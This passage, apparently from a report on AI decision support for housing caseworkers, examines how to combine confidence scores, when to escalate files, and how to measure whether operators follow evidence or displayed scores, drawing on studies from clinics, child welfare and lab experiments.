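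Even with the right denominators, the product is a lower bound on reliability, because the assistant can be right when a component is faulty. For example, the tenant's new pay slip may show the same wages as the old one. If the assistant is right on half of the 316 files with a fault, it is right on 684 + 158 = 842 of the 1,000. Some of the correct answers on faulty files are luck, but Joren and colleagues' results with insufficient passages suggest that such answers are common enough to matter.

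The lower bound also holds only if the assistant never misapplies a clear rule to complete facts. If it did so in 2% of the 684 files with no other fault, only about 670 would be certain to be right. A language model can make such mistakes, so the office should either measure them as a fourth component or stop calling the product a lower bound.

### Multiplying, taking the minimum or showing each figure

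Another simple rule is to take the lowest figure. Sharma and Shah (2026), in *The Agent Operating System (AOS)*, a proposed architecture for networks of AI agents, suggest a weighted geometric mean:

combined score = Π max(ε, c(j))^α(j)

Here c(j) is the score of component j, α(j) is its weight, and the weights add up to 1. The small number ε prevents a component with a score of 0 from reducing the whole result to 0. The table compares the three rules, using equal weights for the geometric mean:

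| Components | Product | Minimum | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95, 0.90, 0.80, in any order | 0.68 | 0.80 | 0.88 |
| 0.80, 0.80, 0.80 | 0.51 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 1, 1, 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.79 |

The minimum shows how bad the worst problem is, but it gives the first two files the same score even though the second has more problems. The geometric mean gives the second and third files nearly the same score, even though the third has a component no better than a coin flip. The product separates the first file from the others, but it can't show that the second needs several checks and the third only one.

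Sharma and Shah recommend keeping the eight components of their confidence signal visible, including data quality and policy certainty. In their example, the scores range from 0.84 for the model to 1.00 for policy, and the system proceeds with a warning because the model and data scores are below their own thresholds. With equal weights, the geometric mean of the eight scores is 0.91, while their product is 0.49. A caseworker would probably react very differently to those two numbers.

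The geometric mean can also hide a complete failure. Suppose seven of the eight components score 1 and policy scores 0 because no rule covers the case. If ε is 0.01, the combined score is still 0.56. Sharma and Shah treat some requirements, such as legal authority to act, as checks that no score can override. A housing office could treat the existence of a rule the same way.

They also warn against counting the same evidence twice. *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments* (Herd, Kelly and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem for safety arguments, which set out why people should believe a system is safe. It uses one operation for separate claims that must all be true and another for several pieces of evidence about the same claim. For example, an applicant must have a low income and be about to lose her home, so uncertainty about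 either lowers confidence in the decision. Two letters confirming her income should raise that confidence.

Suppose two letters say that an applicant is eligible, and each letter is right 90% of the time. If the caseworker starts with even odds that she is eligible and the letters' errors are independent, the two letters together raise the probability to about 99%. Multiplying their reliabilities would give 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, which would wrongly make two letters less convincing than one. If the second letter was copied from the first, it adds almost nothing, so Herd and colleagues use a different operation for dependent evidence.

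Their method also separates disbelief from a lack of evidence. With r pieces of evidence for a claim, s against it and a constant W, usually 2,

belief = r / (r + s + W)

disbelief = s / (r + s + W)

uncertainty = W / (r + s + W)

If five past rulings favour a sofa being suitable and five go against it, belief and disbelief are both 0.42 and uncertainty is 0.17. With no past rulings, uncertainty is 1. A single probability would be 0.5 in both cases, so it would not show whether officials disagree or have yet to rule.

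### What researchers have tested on people

Factorized machine self-confidence is an older proposal for keeping components apart. Israelsen, Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *A Good Bot Always Knows Its Limitations*, developed it for robots and other systems that plan their actions. It has five factors:

- whether the system understood what the user wants
- whether its model and data match the real world
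- whether its method of finding a plan is good enough
- whether the plan is likely to produce an acceptable outcome
- how well the system has done on similar tasks

The system can report the factors separately or combine them. Israelsen and colleagues worked out detailed methods for only two of them, the quality of the planning method and the likely outcome. The factors depend on one another, since the quality of an outcome forecast is limited by the quality of the model used to make it. The factor for model and data is fairly close to data completeness, but none of the five factors measures whether a rule is vague.

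Israelsen and colleagues describe an experiment in which 255 people supervised a simulated delivery vehicle that had to avoid a pursuer. Participants decided whether to authorise or cancel each delivery. They received a large penalty for authorising a delivery that ended in capture and a small one for cancelling. Each participant saw a report on the likely outcome, a report on the planning method, both or neither. Those who saw both performed significantly better than the other groups.

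That is encouraging for detailed reports, but it doesn't show whether separating the components helps, because people who saw both reports had more information than everyone else. To test that, researchers would have to compare both reports with a single score that combined the same information.

In *Investigating the Effects of Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment on Trust and Performance*, Conlon, Szafir and Ahmed (2022) tested one factor, the likely outcome, on 155 people. Participants guided a simulated robot through a grid with hidden craters, either driving it themselves or letting it drive. Before some tasks, the robot reported its confidence on a five-step scale from "very bad" to "very good". Teams failed less often with informed reports than with none. They also abandoned more tasks when they saw a report, so some of the improvement may have come from greater caution. Another group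 saw random reports, but Conlon and colleagues left it out of this comparison, so the result can't show how much the content of the reports mattered.

Participants' stated trust did not rise significantly with informed reports, even though failures fell. This fits the argument in an earlier survey, *Dave...I can assure you ...that it's going to be all right* (Israelsen and Ahmed, 2018), that designers should try to calibrate what people do with a system rather than what they say about it.

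Dixon (2026), in *Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty*, proposes a policy that decides how much authority an organisation should give an AI. It keeps the AI's reported confidence separate from its measured reliability, the organisation's beliefs about current conditions, and the risk of relying on the AI. The final decision is a weighted average:

decision = α × AI's recommendation + (1 − α) × reference recommendation

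If the assistant recommends a grant of $2,000 and the office's standard formula gives $1,200, a weight of α = 0.25 on the assistant's recommendation makes the grant $1,400. The policy updates α as evidence about the AI accumulates. Averaging works for amounts but not for a choice between granting and refusing.

Dixon compared the policy with five simpler ones in simulations and on historical market data. It scored highest when the AI was fragile, improving or consistently good, while a simpler method did better when the AI was persistently poor. The policy was designed to maximise the same objective that the score measured, which probably gave it an advantage.

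The experiments with people support only some forms of factored self-confidence, and only in simulated navigation tasks. Dixon's policy, Sharma and Shah's confidence vector, and Herd and colleagues' rules for combining evidence have not been tested on human operators. None of this work shows how a caseworker would respond to separate figures for retrieval, data and policy.

### More data and more reliance

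A complete file gives the caseworker better grounds for following good advice, but she may respond more to whether the extra data agrees with the assistant. *When Do Individuals Believe in Themselves Rather Than in Artificial Intelligence?* (Lee, Cho and colleagues, 2025) reports six studies in which participants estimated a company's credit rating, saw advice from an AI that was more accurate than they were, and could then revise their estimate. Each study had three sessions, so the researchers could track how people's use of the advice changed with experience.

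In some conditions, participants also saw the company's credit score from the previous year. This made their first estimates less similar to the AI's advice. Participants revised their estimates further towards the advice when the old score was close to it. *The Confidence Equation*, a Journal of Management Studies summary of the research, reports that extra data increased reliance only when it agreed with the AI. When the two conflicted, people relied on their own judgement.

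*When Can AI Reduce Individuals' Anchoring Bias and Enhance Decision Accuracy?*, an earlier version of the research by Lee, Woo and colleagues, recruited participants from South Korean universities. Later replications with full-time employees had broadly similar results. People who moved further towards the AI's advice were more accurate, which is unsurprising because the AI was better at the task.

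Relying more on an AI when other evidence agrees with it can be sensible. If last year's score is informative and the AI didn't use it, agreement between them makes the advice more likely to be right. But last year's score is an extra clue, and the studies didn't test what happens when people receive a missing fact they need for the decision. For the tenant who has changed jobs, a new pay slip should count for more than last year's grant decision, even if only the old decision agrees with the assistant. If the assistant based its recommendation on the old decision, their agreement adds hardly any evidence.

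## When to escalate a case instead of deciding it

A caseworker may still be unsure about a file even after a second search and a request for missing documents. Suppose the assistant recommends refusing a lodger, and she thinks the recommendation is 65% likely to be right. If she rejects it, she has to grant, which is only 35% likely to be right. Her doubts about the assistant are therefore no reason to override it. But 65% may still be too low to act on, in which case she should pass the file to a supervisor.

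### Abstention, routing and escalation

A model abstains when it gives no recommendation, so the operator must decide without advice. Software routes a case when it sends the case to a person, usually because the model's confidence is low. An operator escalates a case when she passes it to someone with more knowledge, time or authority.

Abstention and routing work only if the system detects when its answer may be wrong. For example, *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues) describes an AI agent for power grids that alerts control-room operators in advance when it has low confidence in an action. A housing assistant that is 95% confident because it found a repealed rule would send no such alert, so only the caseworker could catch the mistake.

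Abstention can also change how people treat the advice they receive. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026), participants made a series of personal finance decisions with one of two AI advisers. One advised on every decision, while the other told participants it advised selectively. The researchers chose at random when it would abstain, so its advice was no better than the other adviser's. People who considered themselves experts accepted more advice from the selective adviser, and others tended to accept less.

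Wolczynski and colleagues attribute the experts' response to no longer having to constantly weigh advice against their own judgement. That explanation is less certain than the effect, because they randomly assigned which adviser people received but not how much mental effort they had to make. If the result carries over to the housing office, an assistant that abstains on doubtful files could make experienced caseworkers more receptive to its advice and new ones less receptive.

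### The escalation threshold

Let p be the chance that the better available answer, whether the assistant's or the caseworker's own, is right. Let L be the cost of a wrong decision, k the cost of escalating (including the supervisor's time and the applicant's wait), and e the supervisor's error rate. Then

expected cost of deciding = (1 − p) × L

expected cost of escalating = k + e × L

Deciding is cheaper when (1 − p) × L is less than k + e × L. Dividing by L and rearranging gives the rule for accepting the better answer:

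p > 1 − e − k/L

If a wrong decision costs $1,000, an escalation costs $50, and the supervisor is wrong 2% of the time, the threshold is 1 − 0.02 − 0.05 = 0.93. In the lodger's case, the expected cost is $350 for following the assistant, $650 for overriding it, and $70 for escalating.

If a wrong decision costs only $200, perhaps because the grant is small and the applicant can soon reapply, the threshold is 1 − 0.02 − 0.25 = 0.73. The caseworker should then decide a file herself if the better answer is 80% likely to be right, but she should escalate the same file if an error costs $1,000. In a yes-or-no decision, the better answer is always at least 50% likely to be right, so escalation is never worth $50 when an error costs less than about $104.

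The rule depends on an accurate estimate of p. If the assistant displays 95% confidence on files where it is right 85% of the time, a caseworker who relies on that figure will decide those files at an expected cost of $150 each, when escalating would cost $70.

### Chow's rule and learning to defer

Chow set out the general form of this rule in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970), for pattern recognition systems that can reject an input instead of classifying it. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the version for two classes. If an error has a loss of 1 and a rejection has a loss of c, the system should answer "yes" when the probability of "yes" is above 1 − c, answer "no" when it is below c, and reject the input when it is in between.

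In the housing office, c = e + k/L. With c = 0.07, the caseworker grants when the applicant is more than 93% likely to be eligible, refuses when the applicant is less than 7% likely to be eligible, and escalates the rest. She only needs to know which of these three ranges the probability falls in, so the difference between 95% and 99% doesn't change what she should do.

Chow's rule applies the same penalty to every rejection, but the person who receives the case makes more mistakes on some cases than on others. In *Predict Responsibly*, Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017) therefore proposed learning to defer, which trains a model to hand over a case only when the next decision-maker is likely to do better. They prove that this is equivalent to using a fixed penalty if the next decision-maker's expected loss is the same on every case.

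In their example, a model for detecting skin cancer is unreliable on melanomas without pigment. If the doctor is even worse at recognising them, the model should answer despite its uncertainty. Similarly, the caseworker's supervisor may be right on 98% of lodger cases but only 70% of cases that depend on whether a sofa is "suitable accommodation". With e = 0.3, the threshold drops from 0.93 to 0.65. If the caseworker's own answer is 68% likely to be right, asking that supervisor is no longer worthwhile, although asking someone who can settle the meaning of the term might be.

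A more recent paper, *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (Montreuil, Montreuil and colleagues, 2026), describes a system that learns both which expert should get a case and what information to send with it, taking into account the cost of each. A supervisor deciding about the sofa might need past rulings on "suitable" more than the applicant's bank statements.

### Limited expert time

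The threshold assumes that the supervisor can take every file that falls below it. If she can't, the office should send her the files where escalation saves the most:

saving = (1 − p − e) × L − k

The table applies this to five files, again with k = $50 and e = 0.02.

| File | Chance that the better answer is right | Cost of an error | Saving from escalation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | $1,000 | $330 |
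| B | 75% | $1,000 | $180 |
| C | 50% | $200 | $46 |
| D | 90% | $1,000 | $30 |
| E | 70% | $200 | $6 |

All five cases are below their thresholds. If the supervisor has time for two, and each takes her equally long, she should get A and B. The caseworker keeps C, though it is the least certain, because a mistake on it would be less serious.

The office can get the same result by adding $100 to the cost of each escalation, to represent the other files the supervisor could have handled in that time. The threshold for errors costing $1,000 then falls to 0.83, and no file with a $200 error qualifies. The right surcharge depends on how busy the supervisor is, so a threshold that works one day may send her too many files on a busier day.

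Alves, Leitão and colleagues (2024), in *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints*, criticise earlier methods for ignoring limits on experts' workloads. If one expert outperformed everyone else, those methods would send her every case. Their own method estimates how likely each expert is to be right on each case, then assigns the whole batch to minimise the cost of errors within each expert's workload limit. In tests on fraud alerts with teams of nine simulated analysts, this reduced the cost of errors by an average of 8.4%. Real analysts might be harder to predict.

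They also argue against training a model to specialise in the cases it will keep. Such a model will be worst on the cases it normally passes to experts, which becomes a problem when the experts are away and it has to decide those cases itself.

### Wrong refusals and wrong payments

A single L treats a wrong refusal and a wrong payment as equally bad. Suppose the office values a wrong payment at $1,000 and a wrong refusal, which may leave someone homeless, at $3,000. If q is the probability that the applicant is eligible, the expected costs are:

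granting = (1 − q) × 1,000

refusing = q × 3,000

escalating = 50 + 0.02 × [q × 3,000 + (1 − q) × 1,000]

Granting is cheapest when q is above about 89%, and refusing is cheapest when q is below about 2.4%. The caseworker therefore needs to be 89% sure to grant but almost 98% sure to refuse. A 95% chance of being right is enough for a payment and not for a refusal. (Putting each cost into the simpler formula gives 93% and 96%, because it ignores the fact that the supervisor can make either kind of error.)

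Separate thresholds can also help when the estimated probabilities are wrong. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that Chow's rule then no longer gives the best trade-off between errors and rejections. It reports that a threshold for each class gave better results in a test on remote-sensing images. If the housing assistant were overconfident only when recommending refusal, the office could raise the threshold for refusals alone.

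Few offices could say how much harm a wrong refusal does. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) notes that this information is usually missing, and discusses a method that instead limits the share of each class that a system may decline to classify. The housing office could similarly limit how many eligible applicants wait for a supervisor.

### When AI advice replaces "I don't know"

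Operators can use any of these rules only if they recognise that neither answer is good enough. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) tested whether access to AI affects this. In five experiments, 3,132 people answered six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. They could always decline to answer. Some could also consult an AI, and in the last experiment its answer appeared automatically.

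To make the advice wrong, the researchers chose details that rarely appear in text and used a model, Step 3.5 Flash, that almost always got them wrong. In three of the experiments, some participants earned 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining to answer. The table shows how often people declined.

| Experiment | Incentives | Declined without AI | Declined with AI |
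|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | No | 36% | 6% |
| 1b | No | 44% | 3% |
| 2 | No | 17% | 1% |
| 2 | Yes | 21% | 2% |
| 3 | No | 32% | 2% |
| 3 | Yes | 41% | 8% |
| 4 (automatic advice) | No | 35% | 1% |
| 4 (automatic advice) | Yes | 39% | 7% |

Access to AI nearly eliminated "I don't know" answers, and incentives brought back only a small share of them. Marcoccia and colleagues had predicted that incentives would have less effect on how often people declined to answer when AI was available, but they found no significant evidence of this. Incentives led people to consult the AI less (on 4.5 of six questions instead of 5.3 in the third experiment) and to give more right answers when they had access to it.

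The overall results were still poor. Without incentives, people with AI were right about 9% of the time, compared with 27.5% for people without it. Yet their average confidence in the second experiment was 76 out of 100, compared with 30 for people without AI. With these incentives, answering made sense only if the answer was more than 50% likely to be right. People with AI in the third experiment lost about 6 cents per question. They would have lost nothing by declining every question.

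Marcoccia and colleagues argue that the drop in "I don't know" answers can't be sensible delegation, since the advice was usually wrong. But participants couldn't see that it was wrong. They may have expected the AI to be right more than half the time, which would have made answering reasonable. That expectation wasn't absurd, since the newer models the researchers checked often got most of the questions right. The stronger evidence of harm is that people with AI gave fewer right answers in total, so some must have given up answers they would otherwise have got right. The experiments don't show how often people would decline to answer if the advice were usually correct, in which case declining less could be an improvement.

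Declining a quiz question resembles escalating a case, since both require a person to admit that she doesn't know enough. Having an answer on the screen may make this harder for a caseworker too. But nobody else answered the questions that participants declined, whereas escalation usually produces a better answer, which gives a caseworker more reason to use it. Escalation also takes up a colleague's time and reveals the caseworker's doubt, which participants didn't have to worry about. Caseworkers are trained and accountable for the outcome, while participants had at most 60 cents to gain. The experiments are therefore a reason to check whether escalations fall when an office introduces an assistant, but they don't show how large any fall would be.

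### Workload and blame at work

Hospitals provide better evidence about the pressures on people who escalate. *Gatekeepers at Work* (Freeman, Savva and Scholtes, 2016) analysed 16,355 births at a British hospital where midwives decided with their patients whether to call in a doctor. As the workload rose from very low to very high (0.39 to 1.90 patients per midwife), women whose labour had been induced became 14.2% more likely to have a doctor-led delivery. The study was observational but used statistical methods to account for differences between patients.

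The expert's workload seems to have the opposite effect. Freeman and colleagues cite research showing that emergency patients are less likely to be admitted to intensive care when it is fuller. Some reduction in admissions follows from the rule for limited expert time, but Freeman and colleagues also report that patients turned away or discharged early were more likely to need costly readmission.

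Heavy caseloads made midwives refer more patients, which saved them time. A heavy caseload could instead make a caseworker escalate less, because accepting the assistant's recommendation may be quicker than explaining a difficult file to a supervisor.

Some hospitals use early warning scores, which combine a patient's vital signs to indicate when staff should call for help. In *Why do healthcare professionals fail to escalate*, O'Neill, Clyne and colleagues (2021) reviewed 18 interview and observation studies from seven countries to find out why staff don't always call. Fear of a reprimand or of looking stupid came up in seven studies, and the perceived workload of the emergency team in six. Overconfidence was a barrier in five studies and lack of confidence in three. These counts don't measure how many calls each problem prevents.

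Fear adds a private cost to k, which lowers the threshold. If the caseworker dreads a supervisor's irritation as much as a $150 loss to the office, she will act as if escalation cost $200, and her threshold will fall from 0.93 to 0.78. Overconfidence raises her estimate of p, so she may keep a file that she would willingly have escalated if she had estimated p correctly. A friendlier supervisor would reduce the fear but not the overconfidence.

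It is unclear which problem is more common. *Performance of the Afferent Limb of Rapid Response Systems*, another review, cites a study in which staff believed the situation was under control in 51.8% of missed calls, and a survey in which 15.4% of Canadian nurses reported fear of criticism. The figures measure different things, but they suggest reassuring staff about criticism would not be enough.

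Rank can also deter people from escalating. A nurse in *We Don't Want to Cry Wolf* described how hard it was to call the emergency team after the patient's doctor had told her to do nothing, because it felt like going behind the doctor's back. A caseworker might feel similarly reluctant to question an AI assistant that her managers chose, even though it doesn't outrank her.

Blame can narrow people's attention as well as make them more careful. In *Recognising the deterioration of patients in acute care wards*, nurses who feared blame concentrated on patients already known to be very ill, which made it harder to shift their attention when another patient got worse. If the housing office criticised caseworkers only for mistakes on files marked "weak evidence", they might stop looking for problems in the files marked "strong".

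Too many escalations can also weaken the response to later ones. In *Clinician Perspectives of Barriers to Effective Implementation of a Rapid Response System*, a junior doctor said repeated unnecessary calls made them less inclined to hurry. Nurses in the same study put off calling doctors who seemed overworked or annoyed. A supervisor who receives dozens of easy files may similarly start to skim them, and her error rate on the difficult ones could then rise well above the 2% that made escalation worthwhile.

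## How to observe whether operators follow the evidence

The housing office needs more than usage figures to find out whether its caseworkers follow well-supported recommendations and escalate doubtful ones. Chen, Esposito and colleagues report in *Evaluating a GenAI-powered assistive chatbot for caseworkers* that about 65% of the caseworkers in Nava's Los Angeles pilot used the chatbot, sending an average of 14 prompts each, and that use declined over time. The office can't tell from figures like these whether a chatbot changed anyone's answer or made it better.

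### The case record

For each file, the office should record six things. The table fills them in for the lodger.

| What to record | The lodger's file |
|---|---|
| The caseworker's answer before advice, and how sure she is | Grant, 60% sure |
| The advice | Refuse |
| The displayed score | 90% |
| Independent ratings of the evidence | Retrieval 0.80, data 0.95, policy 0.90 |
| The action she took | Followed the advice |
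| The correct decision, established later | Grant |

*Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis* recommends a similar record for doctors that includes their first decision, the AI's result, their final decision and any override. It also describes an experiment by Edström and colleagues in which 20 operators scanned the same five patients with ultrasound. The AI's accuracy ranged from 40% to 100% depending on the operator. A housing assistant may likewise give different advice depending on which documents a caseworker uploads, so the office should also keep a copy of the file as the assistant read it.

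Someone other than the caseworker should rate the evidence, using the sources and documents available at the time. The rater should not see the displayed score, because she might copy it. She also should not see the outcome, because evidence for a decision that turned out wrong tends to look weak in hindsight.

The office also has to record what caseworkers do, because asking them how much they trusted a recommendation is a poor substitute. In *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, participants trusted incorrect recommendations less on average but still accepted half of them.

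### The follow curve and the escalation curve

With enough records, the office can plot two curves against evidence strength, s:

follow rate(s) = disagreements in which she followed the advice / all disagreements at strength s

escalation rate(s) = files she escalated / all files at strength s

When a caseworker disagrees with a recommendation and escalates it, the recommendation still counts in the denominator of the follow rate. Without these cases, a caseworker who escalates 40 of 50 weak recommendations and follows eight of the other ten would have a follow rate of 80%, though she follows only 16% of the 50.

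If her trust is calibrated and she acts on it, the follow rate should rise with evidence strength. It shouldn't simply equal the assistant's reliability, though. A caseworker who follows 70% of the recommendations that are 70% likely to be right, choosing at random, will be right on 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58% of those files. Following all of them would get 70% right. The ideal curve is therefore close to a step, with a low follow rate where the assistant is less likely than she is to be right and a high one where it is more likely. Real curves will slope more gently because she knows more about some files than others. A curve that is too high or too low everywhere indicates the wrong amount of reliance, and a flat one indicates that she follows the wrong files. (Reliance loss and discrimination loss measure what these two faults cost.)

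The escalation rate should be highest where neither answer is well supported, which is not always where the assistant's evidence is weakest. The caseworker can decide a file herself if the assistant missed a rule she knows, but if the rule is vague, she is probably as unsure as the assistant. The office should plot the curves separately for retrieval, data and policy, since each weakness calls for a different response.

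*AI Revolution on Chat Bot* (2024) describes a randomised trial of two support bots for Microsoft developers with login problems, one based on menus and the other on GPT. The main outcome was whether a developer escalated the question to an engineer. Without a measure of evidence strength, a fall in escalations in such a trial could mean that the new bot is giving better answers or that people are accepting bad ones.

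*Quantifying Calibration* (Goroza, McCarthy-Bui and colleagues, 2025) describes a planned experiment that would give a different kind of reliance curve. Participants sort puzzle pieces with an automated agent that can handle 20%, 50% or 80% of them in time, and they can change at any moment how much of the work they give it. The agent's capability changes only between rounds, so the curve would show whether people rely more on a better agent. But the housing office also needs to know whether caseworkers can tell good advice from bad when both come from the same assistant.

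### Why ordinary logs are ambiguous

A good assistant displays high scores on files with strong evidence and low scores on files with weak evidence. This helps caseworkers but makes the follow curve hard to interpret. Suppose the score and the evidence always match, and caseworkers follow 90% of strong recommendations and 35% of weak ones. They may be reading the sources, or they may be looking only at the score. Either habit would produce the same log, however many files it contained, but caseworkers who look only at the score have no way to notice when it is wrong.

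Some strong files will have low scores and some weak files will have high ones. An analyst could compare these files, but only after finding out why the scores don't match the evidence. A score may be low because the name on the lease differs from the name on the application. If the caseworker also notices this and rejects the advice for that reason, the log will look the same as if she had followed the score.

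### A trial with four cells

Researchers can separate the two explanations by varying the score and the evidence independently. They take closed files and prepare two versions of each, with the same recommendation in both. In one version, the assistant's sources and the applicant's documents fully support the recommendation. In the other, the researchers remove a necessary passage or replace the current pay slip with an old one. They then show a high or low score at random, which gives four combinations. Each caseworker sees only one version of a file and gives her own answer before she sees the advice.

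Suppose the trial finds these follow rates among disagreements:

| | High score | Low score | Effect of the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong evidence | 90% | 40% | 50 points |
| Weak evidence | 85% | 35% | 50 points |
| Effect of the evidence | 5 points | 5 points | |

Changing the displayed score changes how often these caseworkers follow recommendations by 50 percentage points, while changing the strength of the evidence changes it by only 5. Yet in an ordinary log they could appear to follow the evidence. If 90% of strong files had high scores and 90% of weak files had low ones, they would follow 0.9 × 90% + 0.1 × 40% = 85% of recommendations on strong files and 0.1 × 85% + 0.9 × 35% = 40% on weak ones. Nearly all of that 45-point gap would be due to the score.

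A busy caseworker may reasonably use the score as a summary of evidence she has no time to read, but she has little protection when it fails. Suppose, as in an earlier example, the assistant is right in 90% of disagreements with strong evidence and 30% of those with weak evidence. When the scores match the evidence on 90% of files, these caseworkers get 66 of every 100 disagreements right, compared with 60 if they followed every recommendation. If a fault made the scores random, the caseworkers would get only 54 right. Someone who followed the evidence would get 80 right in both situations.

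*When Should I Trust This?* (2026) reports an experiment with a related design, using questions about gardening, mathematics and medicine. It varied whether a chatbot's answer was correct and whether people saw a confidence label, a percentage, a source label or no indicator. Participants judged a screenshot of a conversation. The experiment measured their perceptions of the chatbot, including how accurate they thought the response was, but a trial for the housing office would need to measure decisions.

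The trial would also need to be large. With 100 disagreements in each cell, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 42 to 58 points for the effect of the score and from −3 to 13 for the effect of the evidence, so the trial couldn't distinguish a 5-point effect of the evidence from no effect. With 400 in each cell, the interval for the evidence would narrow to about 1 to 9. If caseworkers disagree with the assistant on a fifth of files, reaching 400 per cell would take 8,000 readings. Even these intervals are too narrow if a few caseworkers make most of the decisions, because decisions by the same person tend to be similar.

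### The matching regression

Let E be 1 for strong evidence and 0 for weak, and let S be 1 for a high score and 0 for a low one. The four follow rates fit this equation exactly:

follow rate = 35% + 5% × E + 50% × S

To account for differences between people and files, researchers usually model the log-odds of following:

log-odds of following = b0 + b1 × E + b2 × S + b3 × E × S + u(operator) + v(file)

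Here u is how readily a caseworker follows advice in general, and v is how readily people follow the advice on a given file. If we ignore u and v, the four rates give b1 = 0.21 for the evidence and b2 = 2.35 for the score. The term b3 allows the effect of the evidence to depend on the score. It is 0.25 even though the evidence adds 5 percentage points in both columns, because a move from 85% to 90% is a larger change in log-odds than a move from 35% to 40%. Researchers should therefore report the effects in percentage points too.

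Both u and v can matter. Gosciak and colleagues found that caseworkers who had agreed with the chatbot more often were more likely to agree with it again, and concluded that agreement depended mainly on a person's general inclination. By contrast, *The Decision to Verify* (2026) reports a regression in which people's accuracy with a chatbot varied considerably between questions but hardly at all between participants. The predictors alone explained about 19% of the variation, and adding the differences between questions and participants raised this to 43%.

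The office could replace E with separate terms for retrieval, data and policy to see whether caseworkers notice some weaknesses and miss others. It could also fit the same equation to escalations.

### A software fault in child protection

A software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, produced something close to the four-cell trial. Staff on the county's child-welfare hotline decide which calls to investigate. In August 2016, they began to see a risk score from 1 to 20, calculated from administrative records. Faulty database queries sometimes returned zeros for parts of a family's history, so some displayed scores were wrong. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compared the displayed scores with those staff should have seen for 11,802 referrals.

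Staff often corrected for the fault. Among calls with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose correct score was higher and about 30% of the rest. The display was similar for both groups, so the gap probably reflects what staff learned from the call and the records. The tool was meant to flag the riskiest calls, and staff needed a supervisor's approval to skip investigating a flagged call. They investigated 66% of all flagged calls but 57% of those flagged by mistake. Among calls that should have been flagged, they investigated roughly the same share whatever score they saw.

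This is almost the reverse of the invented trial, since the evidence changed decisions a lot and the displayed score changed them little. But nobody assigned the errors at random, and staff did not record a decision before seeing the score. It is also unclear why investigations of the riskiest calls rose from 58% to 71% after the tool's introduction if the displayed score made no difference among those calls. Large errors were uncommon, so there may have been too few badly wrong scores to detect their influence.

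De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that staff did well because they could still consult the original records and had done the job before the tool existed. Newer staff might rely on the score more. The same could happen in the housing office if caseworkers started reading the assistant's summary instead of the file.

### Agreement without reliance

Recording a first answer separates reliance from agreement, but it can also change behaviour. Once the caseworker has answered "grant", she may anchor on that answer and give the advice too little weight. The office can test this by asking for a first answer on a random half of files. If caseworkers finally agree with the assistant on 70% of those files and 80% of the others, asking for a first answer is reducing agreement by 10 percentage points.

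A separate control group that sees no advice avoids this problem. In Gosciak and colleagues' study, 35 questions came with a wrong suggestion for some participants. On these questions, caseworkers without a chatbot were right 38% of the time. A correct suggestion raised this to 73%, and a wrong one lowered it to 18.5%.

Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, made a comparison like this with real patients. Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi, used a language model to check clinicians' notes and show a green, yellow or red signal. Clinicians had to acknowledge a red alert before continuing but could leave their decision unchanged. Penda gave about half its clinicians, chosen at random, access to these signals. For the others, the model ran in "shadow mode", logging its alerts without showing them. The study covered 39,849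 visits.

By the later weeks, 20% of visits ended with an unresolved red alert when clinicians could see the alerts, compared with 40% when they couldn't. Access to the tool therefore accounts for only about 20 points of the 80% of visits that ended without a red alert in the first group. With a log from that group alone, a reader could wrongly credit the tool with all 80%. Some of the tool's effect came from learning, as clinicians with access also triggered fewer red alerts in the first place. The share of their visits that started with a red alert fell from 45% to 35%.

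A lower rate of unresolved alerts doesn't prove that clinicians followed the right ones. The two groups had similar rates at the start of the study, and differed after Penda fixed technical problems, coached clinicians and told them how they ranked against colleagues on this measure. Those incentives would reward resolving a mistaken alert as much as a correct one. Still, doctors who didn't know which clinicians had access to the tool found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in the group with access, so the tool probably helped on balance. OpenAI, whose model Penda used, funded the study and took part in the analysis.

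The colours were more informative about some decisions than others. The doctors found diagnostic errors in 46% of visits that ended with a red signal for diagnosis, 35% of those that ended yellow and 21% of those that ended green. For the choice of tests, the rates were 29%, 33% and 31%, so the colour gave no useful information. A clinician whose reliance tracked reliability would have taken a red alert about a diagnosis more seriously than one about a test. (The comparison is imperfect because clinicians had already acted on some alerts by the end of the visit.)

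### Deciding who was right

Audits that concentrate on unusual files distort estimates of the assistant's error rate, much as appeals do. Suppose the office audits all 100 files on which caseworkers overrode the assistant and a random 90 of the 900 on which they accepted its advice. The assistant was wrong on 60 of the overridden files and nine of the audited accepted ones. Counting every audited file equally gives an error rate of 69 / 190 = 36%. But each audited accepted file represents ten, so the best estimate is (60 + 90) / 1,000 = 15%. This correction works only if the office chose the 90 files at random. In Allegheny County, nobody knows how many of the calls that staff declined to investigate concerned children who needed help.

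The people who judge outcomes may also disagree. Korom and colleagues had 108 doctors review a random sample of 5,666 visits, and about a quarter of the visits had two reviewers. Agreement on whether a visit contained an error was only 0.22 to 0.29, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

A study in two Nigerian clinics illustrates how much the choice of judge can matter. Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026), in *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, had 21 health workers examine 660 patients, write a care plan, read a language model's comments and revise the plan. A doctor then saw the same patient independently and compared the two plans without knowing which was which. (Because of a software error, the order of the plans was not random at first, so the doctors' ratings come from a smaller group of patients.)

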